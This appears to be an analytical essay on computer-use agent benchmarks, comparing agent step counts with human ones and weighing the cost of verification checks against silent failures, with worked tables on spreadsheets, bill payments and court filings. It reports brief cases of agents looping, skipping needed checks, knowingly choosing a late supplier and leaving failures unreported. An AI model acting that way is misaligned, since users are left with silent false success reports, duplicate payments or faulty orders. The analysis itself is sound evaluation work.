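*OSWorld-Human* also lists the shortest sequence of actions that its annotators found for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Spreadsheet tasks in LibreOffice Calc need 13.2 actions on average. The paper concludes that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, based on a weighted efficiency score:

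WES = average of (r × human steps / agent steps) × (1 − F / S)

Here r is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, F is the average length of failed attempts, and S is the step limit. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 succeeded on 41.4% of tasks but had a WES of 15.6%, a ratio of 2.7. The 4.3 figure comes from a stricter standard that counts several human actions as one step if they can all follow from the same screenshot.

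These ratios overstate the waste in successful attempts because they include the penalty for long failures. Assuming failed attempts used half the step limit on average, the penalty would halve the score, and successful attempts would be only about 1.3 times as long as the human sequences.

In *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a business-software benchmark from the automation company UiPath, five agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. People needed 5.6 steps for an average simple task, so the least efficient agent used about 13 extra steps. Some of those could have been checks, but a two-step check would account for only two of them.

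The clearest waste is in failed attempts. In failed attempts of more than 50 steps, GTA1 spent 66% of its steps in loops, usually because it kept clicking in the wrong place. When asked to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, it spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops, the worst of which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Those 72 steps would have been enough for 36 two-step checks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two small models, whose failed attempts were 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as their successful ones.

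More reasoning can also shorten a task. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort, the average number of steps (model calls) fell from 56.0 to 32.5, the time fell from 492 to 268 seconds, and the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the agent had repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. More effort didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which took twice as long at medium effort as at low effort and scored the same 91.6%.

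Batching saves time without lowering the score, at least for Astra. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra took 127 seconds per task with batches and 183 without them, and scored 91.6% either way. A good plan also saves time. In five successful runs of a task to clean up a column of film titles, Astra at low effort used between two and seven batches. The seven-batch run entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. The two-batch run filled the whole column at once and took 40 seconds, which saved enough time to reopen the file three times.

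A third option is to make each step cheaper. Wei and colleagues used a small model by default and called a stronger one when the small model seemed stuck. The stronger model also checked progress whenever the agent appeared to have reached a milestone. One such pair solved 58.2% of OSWorld tasks at $0.05 per task, while the stronger model alone solved 60.1% at $0.13. A version that checked at fixed intervals solved 55.1% at $0.07, but it also lacked the detector for stuck agents, so the timing of the checks may not explain the whole difference.

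A wasteful agent can save much more by cutting loops and detours than by skipping checks. An efficient agent has less waste to cut. If Astra needs one more batch to reopen a file, the check adds about 17% to its average time at low effort. As developers remove loops and detours, checks will make up a larger share of the remaining steps, and agents trained with an efficiency reward will have fewer other steps to cut.

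### What 1,000 skipped checks save

Suppose an agent edits 1,000 spreadsheets, 5% of the saves fail without the agent noticing, and a two-step check would let it find and repair 80% of these failures. Checking every save would reduce the number of silent failures from 50 to 10. Skipping the checks therefore saves 2,000 steps and adds 40 silent failures, or 50 steps saved per added failure. If each repair takes another three steps, skipping saves 2,120 steps, or 53 per added failure.

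At 11 seconds per step, the 2,000 steps take about six hours, so the user saves nine minutes for each additional silent failure. With the slower agents of 2025, at 25 seconds per step, the user would save 21 minutes. If an agent can close and reopen the file in a single 15-second batch, skipping that check would save only about six minutes, and $2.27 in model fees, per added failure.

The result depends heavily on how often saves fail. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and uses 11 seconds per step.

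| Saves that fail | Silent failures added per 1,000 tasks | Steps saved per added failure | Time saved per added failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 2,500 | 7.7 hours |
| 1% | 8 | 250 | 46 minutes |
| 5% | 40 | 50 | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 160 | 12.5 | 2 minutes |

Published rates of silent failure can't fill in the first column, because they include misread instructions and other errors that reopening a file would not reveal.

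The quality of the check also matters. With a check only as good as those Luo and colleagues measured in command-line agents, the agent would catch about 30 of the 50 failed saves and repair 15 of them. If it honestly reported the other 15 it caught, those would no longer be silent either, so skipping the check would save about 66 steps per added silent failure. Counting only repairs would make the check look half as useful.

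### A shopping list, a bill and a court filing

Nine minutes of computer time is worth little if the agent works overnight and more if somebody is waiting for it. The harm from a failure varies much more. A check is worth its cost when the error rate is higher than

cost of the check / (share of failures it rescues × loss from a silent failure)

The next table uses Astra's 9 cents per batch and a check that rescues 80% of failures. The last column adds 15 cents for 15 seconds of a person's waiting time, valued at an assumed $36 an hour. The losses are also assumptions, chosen only to show the range.

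| Task | Assumed loss from a silent failure | Break-even error rate, nobody waiting | Break-even error rate, person waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a shopping list | $1 | 11% | 30% |
| Paying a bill | $50 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Filing a court document before a deadline | $10,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

If 5% of attempts fail, the agent should skip the check for the shopping list but do it for the other two tasks. If each task took 10 steps, MobileRL's reward at full strength would favour skipping the check in all three.

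An early mistake can also spoil later work. In an example from *Anchor* (2026), GPT-5.5 was entering a sales order in business software when a blank row appeared. It noted that the product did not seem to have been selected properly, but continued without reopening the order to check what the software had stored.

The attempt failed eight of the grader's tests, including those for whether the order was confirmed and whether supply covered demand. The skipped check didn't cause all of these failures, because the agent also bought from a supplier it knew would deliver late. According to *Anchor*, the agent should have reopened the order and confirmed the line for 17 units before creating any other orders. A check then takes about as many steps as one at the end, and it can prevent the agent from basing further orders on a faulty order.

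### When a check does harm

The table assumes that a check can't make things worse. That is reasonable if the agent only opens the list of past payments and looks for the new one. But if it doesn't find the payment, it may pay again, and the user will have paid twice if the first payment went through.

*OS-Themis* (2026), a grading system for GUI agents, prompts its reviewer model to look for repeated actions, such as deleting, switching and submitting, that could undo or overshoot the result. A second click on a switch, for example, turns the setting off again.

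False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 bills, 1% of the payments fail, and the check lets the agent fix 80% of those failures, or eight payments. If the check also wrongly reports 1% of the 990 successful payments as missing, and the agent pays those bills again, it makes about 10 duplicate payments. The check then does more harm than good if a duplicate payment is as bad as a missed one. If 5% of payments fail, the same check lets the agent fix 40 and still causes about 10 duplicates.

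False alarms can happen because the agent looks too soon. Most software for running GUI agents waits about two seconds after an action before capturing the screen. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that returns a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds. In one run using this version, Astra opened the Save As dialog, but the screenshot it received didn't show the dialog. Astra took no action for 5.8 seconds, then requested another screenshot, which did show it.

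Astra lost only time in that case. A less careful agent might have pressed the shortcut again or concluded that no dialog was coming. A short pause would have avoided the problem and added little time, but the models didn't use pauses well. The faster version cut the environment's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, yet average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds because the agent took more steps, and its score was nearly the same.

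An agent can reduce both risks by waiting briefly, checking the result in a read-only view, and checking again before repeating an irreversible action. If it is still unsure whether a payment went through, it can tell the user. Current agents may not do this reliably. Cristescu and colleagues found that agents often got stuck when an interface behaved unexpectedly and lacked good ways to explore it without risking irreversible actions.

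### How efficiency scores treat a careful agent

A benchmark can penalise checking even if the training reward doesn't. In the 1,000-spreadsheet example, the human sequence is 10 steps and the step limit is 50. The agent that never checks takes 10 steps on every attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, so its WES is 0.95 × (1 − 10/50), or 76%.

The agent that always checks succeeds 99% of the time. Of its 1,000 attempts, 950 succeed in 12 steps, 40 succeed in 15 after a repair, and 10 fail in 12. The first part of its score is 0.818, and multiplying this by the failure penalty of 0.76 gives a WES of 62%. It has a fifth as many silent failures but scores 14 points lower.

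This is partly because the human sequences contain only the steps needed to complete the task, so any check counts as inefficiency. The penalty for failures makes this worse because it depends on the average length of failed attempts, not on how many there are. As a result, the careful agent's 10 failures lower its score by a larger factor than the other agent's 50.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, divides each task into subgoals and counts the steps an agent spends on each one it completes. The paper describes a low count as a sign that the agent works without "detours or unnecessary verification". GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 4.9 steps per completed subgoal and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 9.9, although Sonnet 5 fully completed slightly more tasks (76.4% compared with 74.8%). The count doesn't distinguish necessary checks from unnecessary ones or detours,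 so it can't show what Sonnet 5's five additional steps per subgoal were for.

*LAMB* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks, offers a better definition of waste. It calls an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and isn't needed for a later step. It judges redundancy by what the agent could have known beforehand, and notes that looking again after a change is often necessary. By this definition, reopening a file once after saving isn't redundant, even if the save turns out to have worked, but reopening it again with no changes in between usually is.

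Reporting steps and success separately is fairer than combining them, but it can still hide the benefit of a check. Suppose the careful agent finds 40 of its 50 failed saves, can't repair any of them, and tells the user about each one. It has the same 95% success rate as the agent that never checks but takes 12 steps instead of 10, so on those two measures it is just slower. A count of false success reports would show the benefit, with 10 for the careful agent and 50 for the other.
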